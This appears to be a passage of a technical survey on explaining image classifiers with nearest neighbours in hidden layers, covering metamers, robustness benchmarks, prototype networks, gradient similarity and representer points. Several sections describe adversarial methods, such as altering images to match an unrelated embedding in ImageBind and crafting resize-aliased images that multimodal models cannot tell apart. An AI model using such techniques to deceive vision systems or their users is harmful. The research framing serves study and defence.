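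Researchers now mostly measure robustness with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's reference benchmark. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the adversarially trained models on RobustBench, which date from 2018 to 2024, with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture:

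| Dataset and largest change per value | Models | Mean accuracy, unaltered images | Mean accuracy under attack | Mean accuracy lost compared with ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack. That is a large improvement on the ordinary network's 0.00%, although Yang and colleagues used a different attack. Small changes still defeat the best model on about a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right. The true share could be higher, because a failed attack doesn't prove that no harmful change exists. Calculating robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard, according to *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. The title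 of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) indicates that theoretical work on the problem continues.

Better robustness of this kind would do little for neighbours found at the input layer. If a CIFAR-10 network withstood every change of up to 8/255 (about 0.031) per pixel value, its label would be guaranteed only within that distance. The nearest real photograph is typically about 0.475 away, measured by the largest difference in any pixel value.

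## Different inputs with nearly the same hidden representation

Two inputs that look unrelated can lie close together in a hidden layer. A search at that layer then returns neighbours that look nothing like the query, even if they correctly indicate the network's prediction. Such pairs are the reverse of adversarial examples, which look almost identical to the original image but get a different prediction.

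### Matching a photograph to an unrelated one

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, made such pairs deliberately. They took a source image $x_s$ and an unrelated guide image $x_g$, and altered the source slightly so that its representation came as close as possible to the guide's:

$$\min_{x'} \|h_l(x') - h_l(x_g)\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \|x' - x_s\|_\infty \le \delta.$$

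They usually set $\delta$ to 10 of the 255 brightness levels, which left the altered image looking like the source, with no visible trace of the guide. Unlike an ordinary adversarial attack, the procedure doesn't aim for any particular label.

The main test used CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and its last hidden layer, FC7, which has 4,096 activations. Across 100 random pairs of source and guide images, the network never gave the altered image the source's label, and it gave it the guide's label in 95% of cases. Five other networks gave it the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases.

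In a further test on 100 pairs per network, Sabour and colleagues compared the three nearest neighbours of each altered image with those of its guide. They left the guide out of the search.

| Network | All three neighbours the same | At least two the same |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 71% | 95% |
| AlexNet | 72% | 97% |
| GoogLeNet | 87% | 100% |
| VGG CNN-S | 84% | 100% |
| AlexNet trained on scenes | 91% | 100% |
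| AlexNet trained on scenes and objects | 85% | 100% |

In one example, the source is a car and the guide is a dog. Someone who saw the altered car next to three dogs would probably conclude that the search had failed. But if the network labels the altered car as a dog, the neighbours correctly indicate its prediction, and they mislead only someone who expects them to resemble the photograph.

Checking whether the neighbours' labels match the prediction would not expose the manipulation, because both have changed to the guide's class. In the tests of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, by contrast, the Carlini-Wagner images changed the network's label, but most of their neighbours still belonged to the original class. Looking for unusual activations wouldn't help much either, since Sabour and colleagues found that the altered images' representations resembled those of ordinary images near the guide.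 Earlier layers are more revealing, because pictures the researchers reconstructed from lower-layer activations looked more like the source, while those from higher layers looked more like the guide.

The remaining 5% of altered images got a label other than the source's or the guide's, even though they nearly matched the guide at FC7. (With only 100 pairs, the true rate could be from about 2% to 11%.) On average, an altered image was still 12% as far from the guide as the source had been, and that distance can exceed the guide's safe radius.

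Training doesn't seem to be the cause. In a CaffeNet with random orthogonal weights, the distance to the guide at FC7 also fell to 12% of its original value. Early layers were much harder to match. At the trained network's second convolutional layer, the altered images were still 66% as far from the guide as the source was.

The linear account of adversarial examples doesn't explain the result well. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source, the altered images never got closer than 80% of the original distance. The method also often failed on handwritten digits and low-resolution images unless the changes were large enough to make the guide visible. A match in one network doesn't reliably carry over to others. Other networks misclassified 54% of the altered images on average, but usually didn't give them the guide's label.

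### Invariance and model metamers

A layer is invariant to a change in the input if its activations stay the same. Classifiers need some invariance, since a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left or the light dims. Simple operations also discard differences. ReLU turns both −3 and −1 into 0, and average pooling discards where a pattern occurs.

In a network where each layer receives only the previous layer's output, no later layer can recover a difference that an earlier one has discarded. The set of inputs with the same representation as $x$ can therefore grow with depth but never shrink:

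$$\{x' : h_l(x') = h_l(x)\} \subseteq \{x' : h_{l+1}(x') = h_{l+1}(x)\}.$$

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for members of these sets that people could not recognize. In perception research, metamers are physically different stimuli that look or sound the same to a person, such as two mixtures of light that appear the same colour. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations in a network as a natural image or sound.

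The procedure starts with random noise and adjusts it until its activations at a chosen layer match those of, say, a photograph of a dog. It doesn't require the result to resemble a photograph, so features to which the layer is invariant can take any form. Feather and colleagues accepted a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the original and its activations matched the original's far better than those of random pairs of natural inputs match each other.

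People sorted metamers from ten image networks into 16 categories, with about 20 participants in each experiment. They could usually recognize metamers from early layers, but their accuracy fell towards chance (about 6%) at the latest layers, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks still classified these metamers about as well as natural images. Results were similar for two speech networks, where people chose among 793 words, and for image networks trained without category labels, so training on labels is not the only cause.

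A metamer used as a query would retrieve much the same neighbours as the photograph it matches. If that photograph showed a dog, a person would be shown several pictures of dogs as the nearest examples to a square of noise. The pictures would be a good guide to the network's label, even though the person could see no dog in the query.

Other networks generally didn't recognize metamers from the late layers of an ordinary network either. Feather and colleagues infer that each network has its own invariances, beyond those the task requires. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this. It finds that late-layer metamers of single networks remain unrecognizable, while images matched to several networks at once can look natural. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the approach to networks that process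 graphs.

However, the noise-like appearance depends partly on the search method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free search to find invariant images that were farther from the original photographs than metamers were. For the late layers of ordinary networks, other networks still recognized these images far more accurately than they recognized metamers. A set of inputs with similar activations can evidently contain both recognizable pictures and noise, and one search method may find mostly one kind. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure is not guaranteed to sample the set evenly.

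Adversarial training made metamers more recognizable in every image network tested, while training with random changes of the same size did not. But among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones didn't have significantly more recognizable metamers.

Adversarial training can also make a network ignore differences that matter. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that networks trained to withstand small changes were more vulnerable to changes that alter an image's true class without altering the prediction. A network that must keep its label under every change up to a certain size must keep it even when one of those changes turns a 3 into an 8. This finding is compatible with adversarially trained networks having more recognizable metamers, because the metamers were generated from noise, while this test used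 small alterations of real images.

### Different pictures with identical logits

Metamers match a network's activations only approximately. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) obtained exact matches in the logits by building an invertible network, whose input can be calculated from its output. The network turns an image into a list with as many numbers as the image has pixel values. The first 1,000, $z_s$, are the logits for the ImageNet classes, and the classifier ignores the rest, $z_n$.

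Because the network is invertible, one can take the logits from one image, combine them with the unused numbers from another, and compute the image that produces this combination:

$$x_{\text{met}} = F^{-1}(z_s, \tilde{z}_n).$$

A network with two input values can show this effect. Suppose it computes $x_1 + x_2$, which it uses as its score, and $x_1 - x_2$, which it ignores. Image A is (3, 1), with outputs of 4 and 2, and image B is (1, 4), with outputs of 5 and −3. Combining A's score of 4 with B's unused value of −3 gives the image (0.5, 3.5). This image has the same score as A but is closer to B, at a distance of 0.71 compared with 3.54 from A.

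Combined images made from real photographs also looked like the photographs that had supplied the unused numbers, but had exactly the same 1,000 class probabilities as the ones that had supplied the logits. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to the 28.7% for VGG19 and 30.4% for ResNet18. Jacobsen and colleagues also used gradient descent to match logits approximately in a standard ResNet152, so the effect isn't limited to invertible networks.

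They attribute it partly to cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. This loss measures how well a network predicts the label, not whether it uses every feature that distinguishes the classes. If fur texture alone identifies every cat in the training data, the network can reach a low loss without using ears or whiskers. In a test with points on two spheres of radius 1 and 10, an invertible network classified every point correctly, yet the researchers could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction.

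In the invertible network, a search that compares only the logits puts a combined image at distance zero from the image that supplied its logits, however different the two look. Comparing the unused numbers as well separates the images, but the distance then includes differences that have no effect on the prediction.

### Vision transformers and multimodal models

Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, applied the same idea as Sabour and colleagues to a much larger model, ImageBind, which represents images, text and other kinds of data in a shared space. Its image encoder has 630 million parameters and turns 150,528 pixel values into an embedding, a vector of 1,024 numbers. Salman and colleagues used gradient descent to adjust an image until its embedding matched that of a chosen target, with changes too small to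 notice. This took about 3,000 steps at one setting and 25,000 at a more cautious one.

ImageBind gave altered photographs of a church, golf carts, a flower pot, a cauliflower and strawberries nearly the same embedding as a photograph of a boy holding a fish, and it classified them like that photograph. The method of altering images also worked on other vision transformers, including BEiT and Swin, and could start from a random image instead of a photograph.

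The encoder's dimensions help explain why both large and small changes to an image can produce a match. Its Jacobian has 1,024 rows and 150,528 columns, so it has a null space of at least 149,504 dimensions. A sufficiently small change in any of those directions leaves the embedding almost unchanged. The embedding changed about 10,000 times as fast in the directions that the matching procedure used as in directions from the null space, and about 100 times as fast as in random directions. Changes too small to see can therefore give an image of a church the embedding of a boy with a fish, while much larger changes in other directions have little effect.

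Salman and colleagues found that the similarity between embeddings changed roughly steadily as they moved from the original image to the altered one. This fits a linear account better than the CaffeNet results did, though the networks and tests differ. Their evidence is mostly examples, so it doesn't give a rate to compare with CaffeNet's 95%. They argue that any classifier that uses only the embedding will classify images with matched embeddings the same way, but this is certain only if the embeddings match exactly.

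Different images can become identical before a multimodal model processes them. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) exploited the step that shrinks an image to the size a model expects. If shrinking replaced each pair of pixels with its average, the pairs (100, 100) and (90, 110) would both become 100. Real software uses more complicated weights, but these can also cancel certain patterns. With bicubic resampling, a common method, adding any multiple of (1, −3, 3, −1) to four adjacent pixels in a row can leave the shrunken image unchanged when the width is halved.

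Cakiroglu and colleagues used such patterns to add marks that a person can see but that disappear in the smaller image. In one pair, the first image contains three marks and the second contains two, so the question "how many marks are there?" has a different correct answer for each. After shrinking, the two images are identical in every bit. The researchers made 45 such pairs for three models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and VisualPRM-8B. They measured the logits for 18 of the pairs, and the difference was exactly zero each time.

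Given the same question, a model must treat both images the same way, and further reasoning can't recover the missing mark. The only remedy is to give the model a different version of the image, such as a crop at higher resolution. A neighbour search that compares the shrunken images has the same limitation, even at layer 0.

These exact matches are unlikely to occur by accident. The construction worked for 17 of 20 bicubic resizing configurations, all of which shrink by a whole-number ratio, and natural images are rarely a suitable size. Resizing 200 benchmark images to fit produced 48 matching pairs, only 8 of which had clearly legible marks.

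Different-looking inputs can also have similar representations without any manipulation. One example is the birds that CIFAR-10 networks mistook for aeroplanes because of the blue sky behind them. *UISearch* (2025) reports another in screenshots of business software. Visibly different screens had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 in one version of CLIP, a widely used image and text model, and 0.96 in another. The averages for two other families of image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, were between 0.87 and 0.91.

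*UISearch* concludes that differences between similarity scores of 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97 are noise, so the search ranks screenshots almost at random. The high average similarities alone don't establish this, since a large component shared by every screenshot's representation could produce them without affecting the ranking. But if the average pair scores about 0.95, a score of 0.95 doesn't mean that two screens look alike.

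### Prototype networks

Some networks use similarity between representations to make their predictions. ProtoPNet, introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2018), classifies an image by comparing its parts with prototypes, which are representations of patches from training images. To explain why it classified a photograph as a particular species of bird, it can show a patch containing the bird's head beside a similar patch from a training image.

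The comparison works as follows. Convolutional layers turn the image into a grid of vectors, and the network computes a similarity between each vector $z_k$ and each prototype $p$:

$$s(z_k, p) = \log \frac{\|z_k - p\| + 1}{\|z_k - p\| + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. The network keeps the highest similarity for each prototype, and a final layer turns these numbers into class scores. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, a distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.69 and a distance of 0.019 gives about 4.

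These similarities determine the prediction, so they are much more closely tied to the output than neighbours retrieved from an ordinary network are. But the matching patches may not look alike to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether they do in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, using ProtoPNets trained to distinguish 200 species of bird.

In their first experiment, they changed pixel values by at most 8 of 255 levels, and only in selected patches. They could make a prototype of a bird's head match another bird's stomach better than that bird's head, while the network still predicted the correct species. To measure how often such changes worked, they took 200 correctly classified images and the five best-matching prototypes for each. They counted an image as a success if they could move the best match for at least one of its five prototypes to a different place.

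| Network inside ProtoPNet | Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Success in moving a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 75.8% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 56.3% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Ordinary | 79.6% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Adversarial | 58.8% | 27.0% |

This measure of success is generous, since the match for only one prototype out of five has to move, and it can move anywhere. Even so, the displayed location of a match can change without any visible change to the input. Adversarial training reduces the problem considerably but lowers accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

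In the second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues used ordinary JPEG compression instead of specially designed changes. They compressed the training images of 100 randomly chosen species at a low quality setting. People can barely see the difference, but the networks learned to rely on it. Accuracy was 80% to 82% on test images with the same pattern of compression, but only 45% to 50% on the uncompressed originals. Similarity to the best-matching prototype also dropped sharply without the compression.

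The explanations did not show this. A user would see two matching patches of feathers and assume that their colour or shape mattered, when the match depended partly on compression. Randomly compressing images of every species during training largely fixed the drop in accuracy. It also made the similarities more stable, but did not fully solve the problem.

ProtoPNet's training may encourage meaningful similarity. According to *This Looks Like That*, the training loss penalizes a patch that lies too close to a prototype of another class, which should make each prototype represent something characteristic of its own class. That characteristic need not be visible, however. In the JPEG experiment, compression helped to distinguish the classes, so the loss did not discourage the network from relying on it.

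*Birds look like cars* (2025) strengthens the criticism by manipulating a newer prototype network, ProtoViT, to use pictures of cars as prototypes. The network still classified bird species with 85% accuracy. The explanation for a bird's classification would then be the car parts that the bird most resembles, according to the network. So good accuracy isn't evidence that the prototypes make sense to a person.

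Hoffmann and colleagues don't dispute that prototypes are useful in general, but they worry about uses such as medical imaging, where a person may not notice a nonsensical match as easily as one that places a bird's head on its stomach.

### Before and after the matched layer

Two inputs can be very different even when their representations at a layer are close. For full representations, the Lipschitz inequality limits how far apart the later layers can move them.

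Limiting the difference between the inputs requires an inequality in the opposite direction:

$$\|h_l(x) - h_l(x')\| \ge c\,\|x - x'\| \quad \text{for some } c > 0.$$

If a layer's representations are always at least $c$ times as far apart as its inputs, for some $c > 0$, then two representations at distance $d$ can come only from inputs at most $d/c$ apart. No such $c$ exists for a layer that maps two different inputs to the same representation. For example, a layer that keeps only the first of two input values gives (5, 0) and (5, 100) the same representation. Even a layer that discards nothing may give only a weak limit. If it keeps the first value and multiplies the second by 0.001, then $c = 0.001$, and two representations 0.1 apart can come from inputs 100 apart.

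A larger $c$ would still limit only the distance between pixel values, and the shifted stripes showed that this distance is a poor measure of visible resemblance. Resemblance also doesn't reveal which visible feature mattered, as the feathers in the JPEG experiment showed. Finding that out requires changing the query and observing the output, as Papernot and McDaniel did when they cropped the football out of the photograph of Obama.

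## Retrieval methods that take the output into account

Plain retrieval ignores the later layers, which causes most of its failures. Several methods use these layers, or the output itself, in the search. Some guarantee that the query and its neighbours agree in output, but that agreement is then no longer evidence about the network.

### Showing the output or filtering by it

Displaying the network's saved output beside each neighbour settles the output claim for that pair.

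A stricter version returns only neighbours whose outputs resemble the query's. In the two-dimensional example, if the probability of "cat" may differ by at most 0.1, the search drops A, which differs by 0.24, and returns B, which differs by 0.07.

As in the search restricted to "basketball" images, agreement among the neighbours is then no longer informative. Suppose the search skips two examples for one query and 400 for another before it finds ten cats. Both displays show ten cats, but the network gives a different label to most of the examples near the second query. Reporting the number of skipped examples would restore much of the lost information.

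The network can also give two inputs the same output for different reasons. It may give two photographs a 0.99 probability of "cat" because of the ears in one and the fur in the other. If it gives most cat photographs in its training set a probability that high, nearly all of them pass the filter, and hidden-layer distance still determines which ones the user sees.

### Weighting activations by their contribution

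A search can instead compare how much each hidden unit adds to the prediction. In a network with a linear final layer, unit $i$ contributes

$$c_i = w_{y,i}\,h_i$$

to the logit of the predicted class $y$, where $w_{y,i}$ is the weight between them. The contributions and a constant add up to the logit.

Kenny and Keane built this into a "twin system", which *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (2019) defines as a network paired with a case-retrieval system that works on the same data and uses feature weights taken from the network. According to *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021), most other methods of this kind compare plain activations.

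In the two-dimensional example, the units contribute $10h_1$ and $0.1h_2$ to the gap between the cat and dog logits:

| | Activations | Contributions to the gap | Distance between activations | Distance between contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (0.05, 0) | (0.5, 0) | – | – |
| A | (−0.05, 0) | (−0.5, 0) | **0.1** | 1 |
| B | (0.05, 3) | (0.5, 0.3) | 3 | **0.3** |

B is now the nearest neighbour, and rescaling the units does not affect this, because the changes to an activation and its outgoing weight cancel in the contribution.

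Contributions also give a simple guarantee. The gap $s$ is a sum of $n$ contributions, so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality

$$|s(x) - s(x')| \le \sqrt{n}\,\|c(x) - c(x')\|.$$

B's gap can differ from the query's by at most $\sqrt{2} \times 0.3 \approx 0.42$. Since the query's gap is 0.5, B must have the same label as the query. This could not be established from the safe radius, because B's distance from the query is sixty times that radius. But with 512 units, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 23, and the guarantee rarely extends far enough to be useful.

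Some of the earlier problems remain. In the network with logits $h_1 - h_2$ and $h_2 - h_1$, the contributions to the cat logit are $h_1$ and $-h_2$, so the distances don't change. Example D is still nearest at 0.85, and example C, which has the same output as the query, is still 7.07 away. The weighting corrects for the size of each unit's effect but doesn't account for effects that cancel. Duplicating units also still changes the distances, although duplicated units now count for too little. Replacing the first unit in the table with twelve copies that split its outgoing weight equally would reduce A's distance to $1/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.29$, making A the nearest neighbour again.

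With more than two classes, contributions to the predicted class's logit can contain no information about a rival class. Suppose the cat logit is $h_1$ and the dog logit is $h_2$. A query at (2, 1) and a stored example at (2, 3) both contribute (2, 0) to the cat logit, so the distance between them is zero, even though the network labels the query "cat" and the stored example "dog". Comparing contributions to the gap between the predicted class's logit and each rival's would fix this, but it requires one vector per rival.

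Before the final layer, no single weight connects a unit to a class, so the method needs another way to measure the unit's effect. Keane and Kenny credit the Korean group with distinguishing global weights, which are the same for every query, from local weights, which vary between queries. Local weights suit a deep network better because a unit's effect can depend on the input. But like the Jacobian, they may be wrong farther from the query.

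*Twin Systems for DeepCBR* says that the weighting helps the neighbours' predictions match the network's, and treats this as evidence that the twin has captured how the network makes its predictions. That conclusion goes too far, because two classifiers can produce the same labels in different ways.

### Gradient similarity

Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2019), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, define the similarity of two inputs $x$ and $x'$ by how much a small adjustment to the parameters $\theta$, made to change the output for $x$, would also change the output for $x'$. The most efficient adjustment follows the gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x)$, and its effect on $f(x')$ is proportional to $\nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x')$. Dividing this dot product by the lengths of both gradients gives their cosine similarity.

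The gradient of the output with respect to a weight is the activation of the unit that feeds the weight, multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to the unit that receives it. Two inputs therefore count as similar when they activate the same units and the output is sensitive to the same units for both. As *Neural Random Projection* (2020) points out, the comparison covers all the activations, so nobody has to choose a layer.

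Charpiat and colleagues prove that for certain networks with a single output, identical gradients imply identical outputs. When the last layer is linear, this is because the gradient for that layer's weights is the last hidden representation, so identical gradients require identical representations. The theorem is therefore no stronger than the guarantee that identical representations give identical outputs, and neither covers examples that are merely close.

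The main drawback is storage. The MobileNetV2 that Hanawa and colleagues tested has 2.2 million parameters, so the gradients for 50,000 images would contain 110 billion numbers. *Neural Random Projection* looks for a smaller representation that needs only a forward pass.

Hanawa and colleagues use the gradient of the loss, which brings in a label: the predicted one for the query and the recorded one for each training example. They derive what this does in logistic regression, where the logits are $Wx$. Let $r$ be the prediction residual, the vector of class probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the label and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the loss for the weights of class $c$ is

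$$\nabla_{w_c} L = r_c\,x.$$

Multiplying the gradients for two examples and adding up over the classes gives

$$\sum_c (r_c\,x)\cdot(r'_c\,x') = (r \cdot r')(x \cdot x').$$

The length of each full gradient is $\|r\|\,\|x\|$, so dividing by both lengths leaves

$$\cos(\nabla L, \nabla L') = \cos(r, r')\,\cos(x, x').$$

Take a query with probabilities of 0.66 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.10 for horse. Its predicted label is "cat", so its residual is (−0.34, 0.24, 0.10). Compare it with two training examples:

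| Recorded label | Probabilities | Residual | Cosine of residuals | Cosine of inputs | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.97 | 0.60 | **0.58** |
| dog | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | (0.1, −0.2, 0.1) | −0.69 | **0.95** | −0.65 |

The dog's input is much more like the query's, but the cat ranks far above the dog because of its label. The residual cosine of two examples with the same label is never negative, because both residuals are negative or zero for that label and positive or zero for every other class.

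With two classes, the residual cosine is exactly 1 for matching labels and −1 for different ones. If all input values are positive, as with pixel brightness, every training example with the predicted label ranks above every example with the other label. This holds even for random weights, so a perfect score on the identical class test would be no evidence of what the model had learned.

The results support this. Gradient cosine had a success rate of 100% on the class test, even with a logistic regression model that classified only 35% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while Euclidean distance between pixels had a success rate of 24%. On the subclass test, Hanawa and colleagues found that the residual cosine alone did no better than chance, so gradient cosine's good score there must depend on the rest of the gradient.

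In a deep network, the same formula gives the last layer's part of the gradient, with the last hidden representation in place of $x$. In the two-dimensional example, with a constant term in the last layer, the cosine between the output gradients is 0.995 for the query and A and 0.32 for the query and B, so the output gradient for this layer alone still selects A. The loss gradient selects B if the recorded labels are "dog" for A and "cat" for B. But because the loss gradient depends on the recorded label, it would select A with a score of 0.995 if an annotator had labelled A "cat", even though the network labels A "dog".

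Gradient cosine also does not reflect how confident the network is. A query with probabilities of 0.70, 0.30 and 0 has a residual of (−0.30, 0.30, 0), and a training example of a cat with 0.99, 0.01 and 0 has (−0.01, 0.01, 0). The residuals point in the same direction, so their cosine is 1. The two examples have the same predicted label and runner-up, but their output distributions are far apart.

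### Representer points

For some models, it is possible to calculate exactly how much each training example adds to a prediction. For linear regression, *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* writes the prediction as a weighted sum of the training labels. Suppose a line through the origin is fitted to two training points, with inputs of 1 and 3 and labels of 1 and 4. For a query at 2, the weights are $2 \times 1/10 = 0.2$ and $2 \times 3/10 = 0.6$, and the prediction is $0.2 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 4 = 2.6$. The second label has three times the weight of the first, although both points are at distance 1 from the query.

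Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, extend this idea to the logits of a neural network. Let $h$ be the last hidden representation and $W$ the final layer's weight matrix, so that $z = Wh$. Suppose training minimizes the average loss over $n$ examples plus a penalty $\lambda\|W\|^2$, and has reached a point where the gradient for $W$ is zero:

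$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,h(x_i)^{\top} + 2\lambda W = 0.$$

Solving for $W$ and multiplying by the query's representation gives the logit for class $c$:

$$z_c(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{i,c}\; h(x_i)\cdot h(x), \qquad \alpha_{i,c} = -\frac{r_{i,c}}{2\lambda n}.$$

A training example raises the logit of its own class and lowers the others if its representation has a positive dot product with the query's. If $2\lambda n = 1$, a training image of a cat with a 0.9 probability of "cat" and a dot product of 20 adds $0.1 \times 20 = 2$ to the cat logit, while one of a dog with a 0.3 probability of "cat" and a dot product of 5 subtracts $0.3 \times 5 = 1.5$. Plain retrieval has no equivalent to examples like the dog, which count against the prediction.

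The sum is exact, but its largest terms may not be representative. With 50,000 training examples, the top ten could account for only a small part of the logit. The residual also shrinks as the network fits an example better, so a training image of a cat with a 0.999 probability of "cat" contributes a hundredth as much as one with a probability of 0.9 and the same dot product. The largest terms therefore tend to come from examples that are badly fitted or have long vectors, and these need not resemble the query.

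A term also does not measure how the prediction would change without that example. Removing the example and retraining would change $W$, and therefore every other term. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language, notes that the method depends only on the final layer's representation, whereas influence functions use the whole model. The sum does not include the training examples' effect on the earlier layers.

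The formula also holds only when the final layer is penalized and its gradient is zero, which ordinary training doesn't ensure. Training the final layer further can bring the gradient to zero, but the sum then explains the adjusted network, not the original. Yeh and colleagues describe the method as fast enough for real-time feedback, and according to the survey it is more numerically stable than influence functions.

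### Letting the neighbours make the prediction

Another solution is to make the prediction from the neighbours' labels, as Deep k-Nearest Neighbors does. The neighbours are then a faithful explanation of that prediction by definition, but not necessarily of the original network's prediction.

In *Improving Trust in Deep Neural Networks with Nearest Neighbors*, Lee, Clarke and colleagues used a network for steering a drone along forest trails, which predicts from a camera image whether the drone is pointing left of the trail, along it or to the right. They replaced the final layer with a vote among the labels of the three training images nearest to the input at the last hidden layer, measured by cosine distance. On 5,184 test images, the vote was right 89.8% of the time and the original network 89.1%.

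Lee and colleagues do not report how often the vote and the network agree, and, as with the text classifiers, one can't infer this from similar accuracies.

Dong and colleagues compare accuracies in the same way. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, their vote was often more accurate than the ResNet18 it came from, with the best results from the middle layers. On CIFAR-10, it matched the network at layers 16 and 19 but was much less accurate at layer 15. They present the higher accuracy as an advantage. It is one for prediction, but it also means that the vote and the network disagree on some images.

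An explanation that is faithful to the vote also doesn't make the vote reliable. All three neighbours agreed for 4,287 of the 4,653 drone images that the vote classified correctly, but also for 261 of the 531 that it got wrong. By Lee and colleagues' counts, unanimous votes were right 94% of the time and split votes only 58%, so their conclusion that agreement is not a reliable sign of a correct prediction is a little harsh. Still, a person who checked only the split votes would miss about half of the errors.

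The neighbours were more useful for finding a flaw in the experiment. In early tests, accuracy was almost perfect, and each test image had a nearly identical neighbour. The images came from video, and a random split had divided adjacent frames between the training and test sets. Lee and colleagues then separated the two sets by at least 16 frames.

Schneider (2023), in *Improving Classifier Decision Boundaries Using Nearest Neighbors*, keeps the original output and averages it with the network's outputs for the three nearest neighbours:

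$$w\,f(x) + (1-w)\,\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} f(x_i).$$

| Network and dataset | Network alone ($w = 1$) | Combined ($w = 0.76$) | Neighbours alone ($w = 0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-10, CIFAR-10 | 85.2% | 85.4% | 85.3% |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | 81.6% | 83.1% | 79.9% |
| ResNet-10, CIFAR-100 | 57.7% | 58.7% | 58.6% |
| VGG13, CIFAR-100 | 50.5% | 53.6% | 44.8% |

Relying on the neighbours alone lowers VGG13's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by almost six percentage points, while combining them with the network's original output improves accuracy for every network. Schneider's default setting is $w = 0.88$, which gives each neighbour a weight of 0.04. At that setting, the combined prediction matched the original one for about 99% of ImageNet images. The user knows exactly how much each neighbour counted, but 88% of the weight is on an output that the neighbours don't explain. Lowering $w$ lets the neighbours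 explain more of the prediction, which may then differ more often from the original network's.

Such a predictor also needs the stored representations and a neighbour search whenever it runs, and its developers have to test it as a new system.

### Adjusting for the remaining differences

The methods so far try to find a neighbour whose output needs no correction. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Comparables XAI*, accept that the neighbour differs and show how much the differences change the output. They borrow the idea from estate agents, who value a house by taking the price of a similar one, a "comparable", and adjusting it for differences in size, condition and location.

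The method changes the neighbour into the query in steps. Let $\chi_0$ be the neighbour, $\chi_T$ the query and the points between them hypothetical cases. For any model,

$$f(x) = f(x_i) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(f(\chi_t) - f(\chi_{t-1})\big),$$

because the intermediate terms cancel. The neighbour can therefore have a very different output and still be part of a complete explanation.

In one of their examples, a comparable house sold for \$600,000. Reducing its living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet takes off \$76,800, improving its condition by one grade adds \$2,800, and moving it slightly closer to the city centre adds \$44,800, for an adjusted price of about \$570,700. A second comparable house has an adjusted price of \$662,300. Averaging the two prices, weighted by similarity, gives an estimate of \$620,200.

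The model predicted only \$504,600 for the house. The adjustments are based on the model, but they are applied to real sale prices, and the model had also predicted too little for both comparables. The result is therefore an estimate of the true price. An explanation of the model's prediction would have to start from its predictions for the comparables.

The order of the steps can affect how large each adjustment is. If a model multiplies size by quality, going from (1, 1) to (2, 3) raises its output from 1 to 6. When size changes first, it accounts for 1 of that increase and quality for 4. When quality changes first, it accounts for 2 and size for 3. Zhang and colleagues also approximate the model with straight segments and favour paths with few, even steps that change each attribute only once. These preferences make the path easier to read but less faithful.

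Their comparables are neighbours in the input attributes, not in a hidden layer. The equation would work equally well for hidden-layer neighbours, but a person has to be able to understand the steps. Steps are easy to understand when they involve floor area and much harder when they involve the pixels of two photographs.

### Whether neighbours help people

Showing neighbours can make people more confident without making them more accurate, and the added confidence is an improvement only when the predictions are reliable. Hanawa and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey in which users had more confidence in predictions explained with similar cases than in those explained with contributing features.

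Later work suggests that the network's mistakes on neighbours are informative. As Zhang and colleagues summarize it, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) found that examples the AI had predicted incorrectly led people to compare similarities and overrule both the AI and their own first impression. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar in interviews with 25 students. Their display listed the model's prediction for each comparable example beside the real value. One participant guessed above the model's prediction because the model's predictions for all the comparable examples had been too low. When the errors went in both directions, participants found them hard to use.

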